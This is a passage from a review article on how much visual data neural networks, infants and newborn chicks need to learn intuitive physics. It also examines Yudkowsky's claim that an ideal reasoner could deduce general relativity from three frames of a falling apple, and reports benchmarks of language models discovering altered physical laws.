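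Xu and Cai trained another V-JEPA for longer, on 2.7 million clips, or about 1,500 hours, from BabyView, the collection of children's head-camera video that Aw and colleagues used. Its accuracy on IntPhys, scored by measuring surprise only around the impossible event, rose from about 50 per cent before training to the mid-50s. The network's size probably does not explain this poor result, because it had 108 million adjustable weights and one of Garrido and colleagues' networks scored over 85 per cent with 115 million. But that network trained on tutorials and processed about 100 times as many clips, so the kind of footage or the length of training could be responsible. Training V-JEPA on BabyView for the full 276 million clips would help to separate their effects.

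Some scores also depend on where researchers measure prediction error. On the test videos made for PLATO, the SAYCam network got about 80 per cent of the continuity pairs right when Xu and Cai averaged its error over the whole picture. When they counted only the error at the place and time of the violation, its score fell to 54 per cent, so most of its apparent success had come from differences elsewhere in the picture. The same change raised the score of the large V-JEPA trained on two million videos from about 68 to 73 per cent.

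### How the Zero-shot World Model works

Aw and colleagues call their design the Zero-shot World Model (ZWM). BabyZWM is the version trained on BabyView. "Zero-shot" means the network receives no labelled examples of the tasks it later performs.

Training uses pairs of frames between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds apart. Each frame is 256 pixels square and divides into 1,024 patches. The network receives a random tenth of the second frame's patches, or 102. When Aw and colleagues revealed ten of these, the error on patches they never revealed fell by 65 per cent compared with revealing none. With all 102, it fell by about 90 per cent.

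After training, the network's weights stay fixed. The researchers obtain other quantities by making a small change to the input and observing how the prediction changes:

1. To track a point, they paint a small white dot on it in the first frame and run the network with and without the dot. The two predictions differ most where the dot reappears. If they put the dot at pixel (100, 80) and the largest difference is at (112, 80), the point has moved 12 pixels to the right.
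2. To compare depths, they use pictures from two cameras side by side as the first and second frames, and track points from one to the other. Nearer points shift further. A point 1 m away shifts twice as far as one 2 m away.
3. To find an object, they copy one patch of it to a new position in the second frame and show the corners of the picture unchanged, which indicates that the camera is still. The network fills in the rest of the object at the new position. Whatever has moved with the patch belongs to the object. The researchers repeat this in eight directions and combine the results.

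People wrote these procedures into ZWM, and they matter to its success. When Aw and colleagues instead tracked points by matching similar internal numbers in the two frames, the smaller BabyZWM's accuracy fell from 61.6 to 52.6 per cent. The training task matters too. Hiding 90 per cent of both frames, instead of only the second, reduced depth accuracy from 94.2 to 71.8 per cent, even with the original procedure.

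### What BabyZWM learned from children's video

BabyView contains 868 hours of video from 34 children, mostly aged between five months and three years. Aw and colleagues also trained a network on the 132 hours that came from one child, recorded between 9 and 30 months, and it did about as well as BabyZWM on most tasks. Versions that received the recordings in order of the child's age did about as well too, although this order is harder for a network because new material can overwrite what it learned earlier.

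Aw and colleagues equate a full training run with 950 hours of video, or 95 days of a child's waking life. They count each of the 102 million pairs as a single frame, which lasts a thirtieth of a second. If each pair instead counts for the time it spans, as V-JEPA's clips do above, the total is about 8,500 hours, equal to ten passes over BabyView or 65 over the single child's video. But most of the physics learning came early. The smaller BabyZWM made 80 per cent of its improvement on the hand test in the first 8.7 per cent of training, which is less than one pass over BabyView by either count.

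The hand test has 100 pairs of frames. They cover whether an object moves as a whole, whether it falls when it loses its support, whether it moves with an object beneath it, whether a push passes from one object to another, and whether an object stays still when nothing touches it. The network receives the first frame and a few patches of the second. One patch shows where the hand ends up, and others along the borders show that the camera has not moved. The network therefore only has to predict how the hand's movement affects the objects.

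A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real second frame than to the first. The larger BabyZWM got 95 per cent right by squared pixel error, and a version trained on 7,000 hours of more varied video got 100 per cent. This test is fairly easy to pass. For objects that lost their support, BabyZWM's predicted motion was off by an average of 23 pixels, almost a tenth of the picture's width.

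V-JEPA 2 scored 91 or 96 per cent, depending on its size, after its standard training, but 37 per cent after training on BabyView. In most cases, the BabyView version's prediction was closer to the first frame, as if nothing had moved. The network had still learned something from the children's video, since a linear probe could use it to sort clips into 400 kinds of action with 54 per cent accuracy. Aw and colleagues scored V-JEPA 2 by its latent representations, so its percentages are not directly comparable with BabyZWM's. Comparing 96 with 37 is fairer because both figures come from the same design and kind of score.

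Aw and colleagues considered adding object permanence to the test but decided this would mainly measure memory, which a network given two frames hardly has. The test also leaves out mass, because a hand can push heavy and light objects equally well. In a separate trial of 12 scenes without a hand, BabyZWM predicted that a light object would stop against a heavy one and a heavy object would push a light one along. The researchers call this result preliminary and give no score.

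### The same network on different tests

Changing the test affected the V-JEPA networks' scores far more than adding video did. V-JEPA 2 scored up to 96 per cent on the hand test but 52 per cent on IntPhys 2, and the 128-hour V-JEPA scored over 70 per cent on IntPhys but 54 per cent on IntPhys 2. This may explain why the results for BabyZWM and SAYCam seem to conflict. In one study, a network trained on 132 hours of a child's video got a nearly perfect physics score, while in the other, even a network trained on 1.73 million hours scored close to chance.

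The tests require different amounts of memory. The hand test requires almost none, while objects stay hidden longer in IntPhys 2 than in IntPhys. V-JEPA can process only a few seconds of video at once, however much it trains on, which may be why scores on IntPhys 2 stay almost flat as training video increases from 128 hours to 1.73 million.

BabyZWM outperformed V-JEPA 2 after training on the same 868 hours of video, which shows that a network's design can change how much video it needs. But BabyZWM is a two-frame network and could not be evaluated as intended on either IntPhys test, so its results provide no estimate of how much video a network needs to learn about hidden objects.

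### What infants have seen by five months

An infant has been awake for about 1,500 hours by the age of five months, assuming ten waking hours a day, as Aw and colleagues do. The true number is probably lower, because newborns sleep more. The 1,500-hour estimate is about three times the footage in SAYCam and almost twice that in BabyView. It is also more than ten times the unique video in V-JEPA's smallest training set, but the network trained on that set processed about 150 times the infant's waking hours in total.

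By that age, infants already react to physically impossible events involving hidden objects, as Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) found with their swinging screen. In *Spatiotemporal continuity, smoothness of motion and object identity in infancy*, Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995) tested four-month-olds with objects that passed behind two narrow screens. Only some of the objects appeared in the gap between the screens. Infants' looking times afterwards suggested that they used this to judge whether there had been one object or two.

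SAYCam starts at six months and BabyView at about five, so neither collection covers the months in which infants reach this point. Later footage shows more crawling, walking and handling of objects. Head cameras also record sharper and more colourful pictures than a young infant sees. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) examines how what infants see early on affects learning. Networks trained on this footage are therefore only a rough model of a five-month-old.

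The tests also differ. Infants in the 1985 study watched one simple event, live and repeatedly. The people who scored 96 per cent on IntPhys 2 were not infants, so the gap between their score and the networks' does not measure how far ahead of the networks a five-month-old is.

### Whether action or touch supplies what is missing

Su and colleagues suggest that children may learn physics by relating what they see to their own movements, and that networks may need similar data. Garrido and colleagues raise the same possibility for interactions between objects, which V-JEPA handles poorly. Neither study trained a network with such data. They base the suggestion on the failure of networks trained on video alone, which could have other causes, such as short memory or too little training.

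The argument is strongest for mass. Suppose two balls look identical but one is three times as heavy. A video of them lying still cannot show the difference, but a video of them colliding can. If the lighter ball rolls at 1 m/s into the stationary heavier one and no energy is lost, it bounces back at 0.5 m/s, whereas with equal masses it would stop. A learner that can act can lift the balls or make them collide, so it doesn't need to wait for someone to film the right collision.

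The argument is weaker for object permanence, since ordinary video is full of things that disappear behind others and come out again. Infants' behaviour also complicates it, because young infants typically fail to search for a hidden object even when they can make the necessary movement, as Spelke (1994) notes in *Early knowledge of object motion*. Their looking suggests that they expect hidden objects to persist before they act on that expectation, so they probably don't learn it from practice at retrieving them. They do move their eyes, heads and hands much earlier, and this could still help.

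Learning by acting is also not enough by itself. *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* tested DreamerV3 and PPO, two programs that learn by choosing actions and receiving rewards. Children did well on three object permanence tasks, but the programs' results were mixed.

### Chicks raised in controlled worlds

Researchers can control everything a newly hatched chick sees, which they cannot do with an infant. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one in a chamber with a virtual room on its walls. For four days, the only object was a virtual one that moved around the room and was never hidden behind anything. The chicks had at most 96 hours of experience, including sleep, and nothing to touch.

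Chicks become attached to the first moving object they see and try to stay near it, so the researchers could test where a chick expected its object to be. Two virtual screens rose, and the object moved behind one of them. In a harder version, a screen slid in front of the object and carried it away. The object then stayed hidden for two minutes. During the first of those minutes, all eight chicks spent more time by the correct screen in the easier version, and seven did in the harder one. The harder version resembles the ball in a moving box, which V-JEPA 2's predictor usually lost track of.

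In a second experiment, four chicks grew up in a world where an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind the other. They saw this thousands of times. Yet in tests, all four waited by the screen the object had gone behind, as did four chicks raised in a normal world. A network trained only on those scenes to predict what comes next would probably have learned the swap, because it happened every time.

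These are small groups of one species, and unlike human infants, chicks can walk and search within days of hatching. Experience also matters, since Wood and colleagues cite earlier work in which chicks raised with objects that visibly jumped from place to place became worse at object permanence. Still, their own result counts against the idea that an animal must touch objects, or watch them disappear and return, before it can expect them to persist.

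Wood and colleagues suggest that part of the preparation happens before birth or hatching. Waves of spontaneous activity cross the developing retina as compact patches that move along continuous paths, much as objects do. If the brain learns from these waves, a newborn is more like a pretrained network than one with random weights, and counting only the hours since birth underestimates its training. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) reports that networks trained on simulated waves develop visual structure similar to a newborn's, though this structure belongs to a much earlier stage of vision than object permanence.

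*A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* describes a way to compare animals and networks directly. Researchers raised chicks with a single rotating object on one background, then tested whether they recognised it against new backgrounds and from new angles. They also placed artificial chicks, controlled by various learning programs, in virtual copies of the chambers and gave them the same tests. Using this method with the swapping screens could show whether a network pretrained on retinal waves resists the false rule as the chicks did.

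## Claims that a world model can be learned from a few frames

The networks in the previous section trained on at least 128 hours of video, and the newly hatched chicks had four days in their chambers. In *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued that an ideal reasoner could learn a lot of physics from three frames. He imagined a superintelligence that uses Bayes' rule to update probabilities on evidence and watches through a webcam as an apple falls. By the third frame, he wrote, it "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis". General relativity is Einstein's theory, which treats gravity as the curvature of space and time. Yudkowsky allowed that the superintelligence might still favor Newtonian mechanics, but added that it might guess general relativity from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

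Considering a hypothesis means giving it some weight, preferring it means rating it above its rivals, and confirming it takes evidence that the rivals fail to predict. Yudkowsky claimed only that the superintelligence would consider general relativity. For the other two, Bayes' rule shows how little the frames contribute:

P(Einstein | frames) / P(Newton | frames) = [P(frames | Einstein) / P(frames | Newton)] × [P(Einstein) / P(Newton)]

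Both theories predict the same pixels for a falling apple, so the fraction in the first square brackets is 1 and the three frames don't change the reasoner's preference between the theories. Astronomers told the theories apart with much finer measurements. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, and starlight bends by 1.75 arcseconds as it grazes the sun.

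The apple appears in the moral of a short story in which stars start to flicker and people on Earth receive a message at one bit per second. They notice that it nearly repeats every 16,384 bits, arrange it into a grid, and eventually interpret the grid as a view of objects in a five-dimensional space. More grids arrive at ten-year intervals. People learn from the second that some of the objects move, and from the third how they accelerate. The people represent an AI, and the slow, rather dim aliens who send the grids represent its makers.

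### The argument in terms of bits

Yudkowsky's argument, with numbers filled in, runs roughly as follows:

1. Frames contain a lot of data. A webcam picture of 1,280 by 720 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, has 22 million bits, so three have 66 million.
2. The basic laws of physics are short. One participant in a later discussion guessed that general relativity would take less than a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, to write down.
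3. An ideal reasoner needs little evidence to single out a short law. Each bit of data can at best halve the remaining possibilities, so 30 bits could reduce a billion hypotheses to one, and 8,000 could single out the law.
4. Three frames therefore contain far more data than the reasoner needs.

The ideal in step 3 is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical method that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express. It gives each program half the weight of a program one bit shorter, then updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It would take infinite computing power. Yudkowsky used it to show how far even a civilisation of Einsteins would fall short of the theoretical limit.

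Step 4 is the weak point because only bits that depend on the law are evidence for it. Yudkowsky noted that repeated data adds nothing, and neither does a bit uncorrelated with the quantity in question. Specifying the apple's position to the nearest pixel takes about 20 bits per frame, so its motion over three frames accounts for about 60 bits out of the 66 million. The rest describe colours, shadows, the background and camera noise. Those bits depend on the laws of physics much less directly, if at all.

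The program must also reproduce the pixels, so besides a law of gravity it has to specify a planet, an apple, a light source and a camera. One commenter argued that this scene description would be much more complex than the laws themselves, so an ideal reasoner might favour stranger laws that produced the pixels more simply. A defender of the claim allowed a megabyte, or 8 million bits, for the scene description. That is about an eighth of the raw data in three frames, and much of that data is repetition.

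### Three frames of a falling apple

Suppose the webcam records 30 frames per second, each metre of the scene covers 500 pixels, and someone drops the apple at the moment of the first frame. In the first four frames, it has fallen 0, 2.7, 10.9 and 24.5 pixels. If y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the distances in the first three frames and Δt is the time between frames, the acceleration appears in the second difference:

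y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁ = gΔt² = 9.81/900 = 0.0109 m

This is about 1.1 cm, or 5.5 pixels. The result is the same if the apple is already moving in the first frame, because its starting velocity cancels out.

If each measured position can be wrong by half a pixel, the second difference can be wrong by up to 2 pixels, because the middle position counts twice. The three frames would show that the apple speeds up, but they would narrow g only to between about 6.2 and 13.4 m/s². Frames further apart give a much more precise estimate. With the first, eighth and fifteenth frames, the second difference is 267 pixels, so the same 2-pixel error is less than 1 per cent of it. A careful reasoner could also use the apple's whole outline to locate it more precisely than half a pixel.

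Better precision would not turn three frames into a test of the law. A path with constant acceleration has three adjustable numbers (starting position, starting velocity and acceleration), so it fits any three heights exactly. The fourth frame provides the first test, because constant acceleration predicts

y₄ = 3y₃ − 3y₂ + y₁

If each measured position can be off by half a pixel, the two sides of the equation can differ by up to 4 pixels even when the acceleration is constant. The second difference would have to change by almost three quarters of its value from one set of three frames to the next to show a clear violation.

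Even a perfect measurement gives the acceleration only in pixels per frame squared. Converting this to metres per second squared requires the scale and the frame rate. If a video shows an apple falling under Earth's gravity at 30 frames per second, the same frames at 12 frames per second would show it falling under about the Moon's gravity.

The frames also do not show that gravity weakens with distance. Over a fall of one metre, g changes by about 3 parts in 10 million, so an inverse-square law looks the same as an inverse-cube law or a constant force. Relativistic corrections are even harder to detect. At the Earth's surface they are less than a billionth, or about 4 billionths of a pixel in the second difference. For an apple, they would look like a slightly different value of g, which the reasoner does not know.

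### Objections and replies

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, made the most detailed case against the claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). The essay argues against a stronger reading than Yudkowsky's wording requires: that after three frames the superintelligence would think Newtonian gravity highly probable, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly probable. titotal accepts that a machine might invent the equations of relativity while exploring mathematics, but denies that it could deduce them from the pictures.

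In one of titotal's examples, two apples fall side by side. Two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart attract each other so weakly that in ten seconds each would move only about a millionth of a millimetre. (titotal gives an even smaller distance, apparently because the calculation leaves out a division by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple several billion times as hard as this attraction does. The apples therefore speed up together without visibly approaching each other, which seems to be evidence against a law that masses attract. To explain the fall by attraction, the reasoner has to suppose that something about 10²⁵ times as heavy as an apple is out of view, and titotal thinks Occam's razor counts heavily against this.

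A commenter replied that any sensible reasoner would assume the world continues beyond the edge of the picture. Solomonoff induction supports the reply, because it favours short descriptions, even of large objects, and a number like 10²⁵ is short to write. But this only means that attraction to something outside the picture remains a possible explanation. The ground might instead pull on everything with a constant force, objects might carry a hidden charge, or the camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship. The spaceship is an awkward example for titotal, because Einstein built general relativity on the principle that gravity and acceleration have the same effects in a small enough region. It still illustrates titotal's main point, that the frames do not show why the apple falls.

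Commenters also argued that an inverse-square law is a natural guess in three dimensions, because an influence that spreads evenly from a point weakens as the area of the sphere it covers grows. titotal agreed that the law deserved consideration, but pointed out that nothing in the frames shows the force varying with distance.

Another commenter questioned why Newton's theory should be the default, since Einstein's equations might be about as simple to a mind fluent in curved geometry. titotal replied that relativity was a natural step for Einstein because he already had Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism and evidence about the speed of light. Solomonoff induction can't neutrally determine which theory is simpler, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. The choice of language stops mattering with enough data, but three frames of an apple may contain too little.

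Several commenters tried to derive physics from the light in the frames rather than from the apple's fall. They suggested that coloured fringes from the lens, or the spectrum of sunlight, might lead to electromagnetism and from there to relativity. This approach at least uses the millions of bits that have nothing to do with the apple's position. But a webcam records only three light totals for each pixel, through filters whose ranges the reasoner doesn't know, and titotal doubts that anyone could reconstruct a spectrum from them. The commenters sketched the derivation but didn't complete it.

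titotal then revealed that both pictures in the essay were computer graphics, made by programs that contained neither theory of gravity. Defenders replied that a real photograph may carry traces of physics that a rendered one lacks. They also suggested that only certain laws allow a universe to contain apples, cameras and someone to send the pictures, so a reasoner could start by working out which laws those are. That might be possible with unlimited computing, but then most of the knowledge would come from simulating universes and very little from the frames.

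In 2008, a reader proposed testing this directly by giving a few frames to a program that approximates the ideal reasoner and seeing whether it derives general relativity. Yudkowsky replied that any AI capable of passing would be too dangerous to test unless someone had already solved the problem of making it friendly, so his claim remains a thought experiment.

Another 2008 commenter objected that Einstein's mind had developed through years of rich experience, and that a mind given only the frames would have nothing to develop from. The people in the story also have an advantage, because they already know calculus, cryptography and a great deal of physics.

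A 2022 contest posed a small real-world version of this problem. A forum member posted an unlabelled binary file and gave other members two weeks to work out what had produced it. They succeeded in two days, partly by noticing that the file stored numbers in a standard computer format and that many of the numbers could be calculated from earlier ones with simple arithmetic. The decoding was impressive, but the people who did it already knew how computers store numbers.

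### What trained networks can show about an ideal reasoner

A network can fail to find a law that is present in its data. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time and can miss a hypothesis that an exhaustive search would find. In the orbit experiments, for example, a transformer represented the force accurately only when given a short window of past positions, although a longer window contains the same information.

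Some results apply even to an ideal reasoner, because they concern the data and not the learner. A sharp single frame of a pendulum does not determine its velocity, and a reasoner cannot use footage of its swings to tell the energy from the energy squared. It can still guess in either case, but the guess comes from its starting assumptions.

The networks that most clearly recovered physical laws from pixels relied on simple scenes and on assumptions about the form of the law, so they do not show that learning from nothing is possible either. Even the ideal reasoner, Solomonoff induction, starts with an assumption, because it gives more weight to shorter programs.

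Learning physics from scratch is also different from adapting quickly with the help of earlier knowledge. A language model can write down Einstein's equations before seeing any frames of the apple, because it has learned them from text. It would therefore meet the weakest version of Yudkowsky's claim without learning anything from the video.

Huang, Liu and colleagues measured this kind of recall in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026). They gave language models descriptions of the inputs and outputs of 118 scientific problems, but no data, and asked for the best published formula for each. Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced the most formulas, 44.1 per cent.

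Adapting a trained model can still take a lot of data. The hanging-lamp generators, for example, were trained on 5,206 extra clips. A test closer to the apple example is to show a trained model a few frames of unfamiliar physics, without further training, and test whether it can identify what has changed.

### Familiar answers in unfamiliar worlds

In *InfiniteWorld*, Zhang, Cheng and Peng (2026) ran such a test with simulated videos. Objects in some videos obey ordinary physics, while in others the researchers changed one or two of six factors: the direction of gravity, the strength of gravity, friction, bounciness, air resistance, and a sideways push that depends on an object's motion. Models that accept both text and video received 12 frames from each clip, in order but without timestamps, and answered questions about them. The same models also answered the questions without the frames,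 to measure how well they could do from the wording and their general knowledge alone.

GPT-5.6 Sol improved the most, from 36.65 per cent without frames to 55.90 per cent with them. It scored 43.75 per cent when the frames were shuffled. Much of the gain therefore came from following the motion through time.

In one task, the models had to say which factor had changed, choosing from four options that included "no change." The table gives the results as percentages, with the last column calculated from the published totals.

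| Model | Altered videos: correct | Altered videos: "nothing changed", no frames | Altered videos: "nothing changed", 12 frames | Ordinary videos: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 21.3 | 94.8 | 63.7 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 31.2 | 28.4 | 34.6 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.8 | 54.4 | 20.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.9 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 14.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.1 | 44.3 | 10.1 | 37.4 |

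Qwen3.8-27B usually answered according to familiar physics even when the frames contradicted it. When given frames, GPT-5.6 Sol rarely made that mistake and identified the change in 59.07 per cent of cases. But it was also wrong on more than 60 per cent of the ordinary videos, so it was not simply relying on the frames. Its success on altered videos may come partly from a tendency to report changes.

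GPT-5.6 Sol was also better at identifying what had changed than how much it had changed. Another task gave it two videos with the same alteration and asked whether a third matched them. It was right 86 per cent of the time when the third did match, but only 32 per cent when the same factor had changed by a different amount. When the task was to estimate quantities such as the strength of gravity, it scored 51.6 per cent with frames and 49.0 per cent without. Always giving the same answer to each type of question scores 58.4 per cent, although Zhang and colleagues chose that rule after seeing the correct answers. The missing times probably contribute to this weakness, since calculating the apple's acceleration from its pixels also requires the frame rate.

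The main comparison covered a range of 2026 systems but not GPT-6 or later OpenAI models, so its scores do not show how well the newest systems adapt.

### When the model can choose its own experiments

titotal argued that physicists found their laws by isolating one variable at a time, which a passive video rarely allows. Measuring the attraction between two balls, for example, took Cavendish a 160 kg ball, a very sensitive balance and a cage to keep out draughts. Several recent benchmarks let language models run experiments in worlds with altered laws. The models receive numbers or descriptions instead of video, so they do not have to find the objects in pixels.

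Zheng, Tam and colleagues built *NewtonBench* (2025) from 12 familiar laws, such as Newton's law of gravitation. They changed operations or exponents to create 108 new laws and placed each in three settings, from a bare equation to a complex system. The model chooses the inputs, such as two masses and a distance, and receives the result. Its final formula counts as correct if it has the right form, whatever the values of its constants.

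GPT-5 found the right form of the law in 75.9 per cent of the benchmark's 324 tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 65.4 per cent. GPT-5 scored 87.5 per cent on the hardest laws on their own, but 40.3 per cent when they were part of a complex system. Even slight noise in the measurements sharply reduced accuracy. Both are 2025 models, and they were told which variables were relevant.

Huang and colleagues ran a similar test with newer models. GPT-6 scored 72.46 per cent, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.69 and GPT-5.5 scored 58.26. The hidden laws were new variants of published ones. A model that submitted the published form without the new terms would score 50 per cent, so these figures partly reflect memory. *PhysGym* addresses this problem by controlling how much prior knowledge a model receives.

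Hidden causes are harder to find. In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 22 simulated worlds to investigate by placing test particles and observing their paths. The models were told that the laws might differ from ours. The model with the most accurate forecasts did not give the best explanations. The strongest models passed about half the worlds but consistently failed when the explanation involved something like an unseen type of particle or an extra dimension. The falling apple poses a similar problem, since explaining its fall by attraction requires an Earth that is mostly out of view.

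*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) classified the errors of a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on NewtonBench and a chemistry benchmark. In about a quarter of the failures, the model identified a conflict between its results and its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis.

In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 12 models in simulated rooms of balls and boxes, each with one altered physical law, and invited them to explore without hinting that anything was unusual. In one room, two balls rose into the air whenever they came close together. The researchers counted a discovery only if the model stated the law correctly and its own experiments supported it.

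GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 16.7 per cent of its runs, and the other 11 models succeeded in none. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra to find a law and gave it a clue about where to look, its success rate rose to 28.6 per cent. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 did not help, because the model usually stopped after about 40 turns. When it could not build its own instruments, it succeeded in only 4.8 per cent of runs.

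Claude Opus 5 also stated the correct law in 16.7 per cent of its runs, but none of its reports had adequate experimental support. GPT-6 Astra's experiments supported 97.6 per cent of its reports, but most of the reports described only part of the law. In one room, it established that the red balls it tested attracted each other, but not how the force changed with distance or whether it applied to other red balls.
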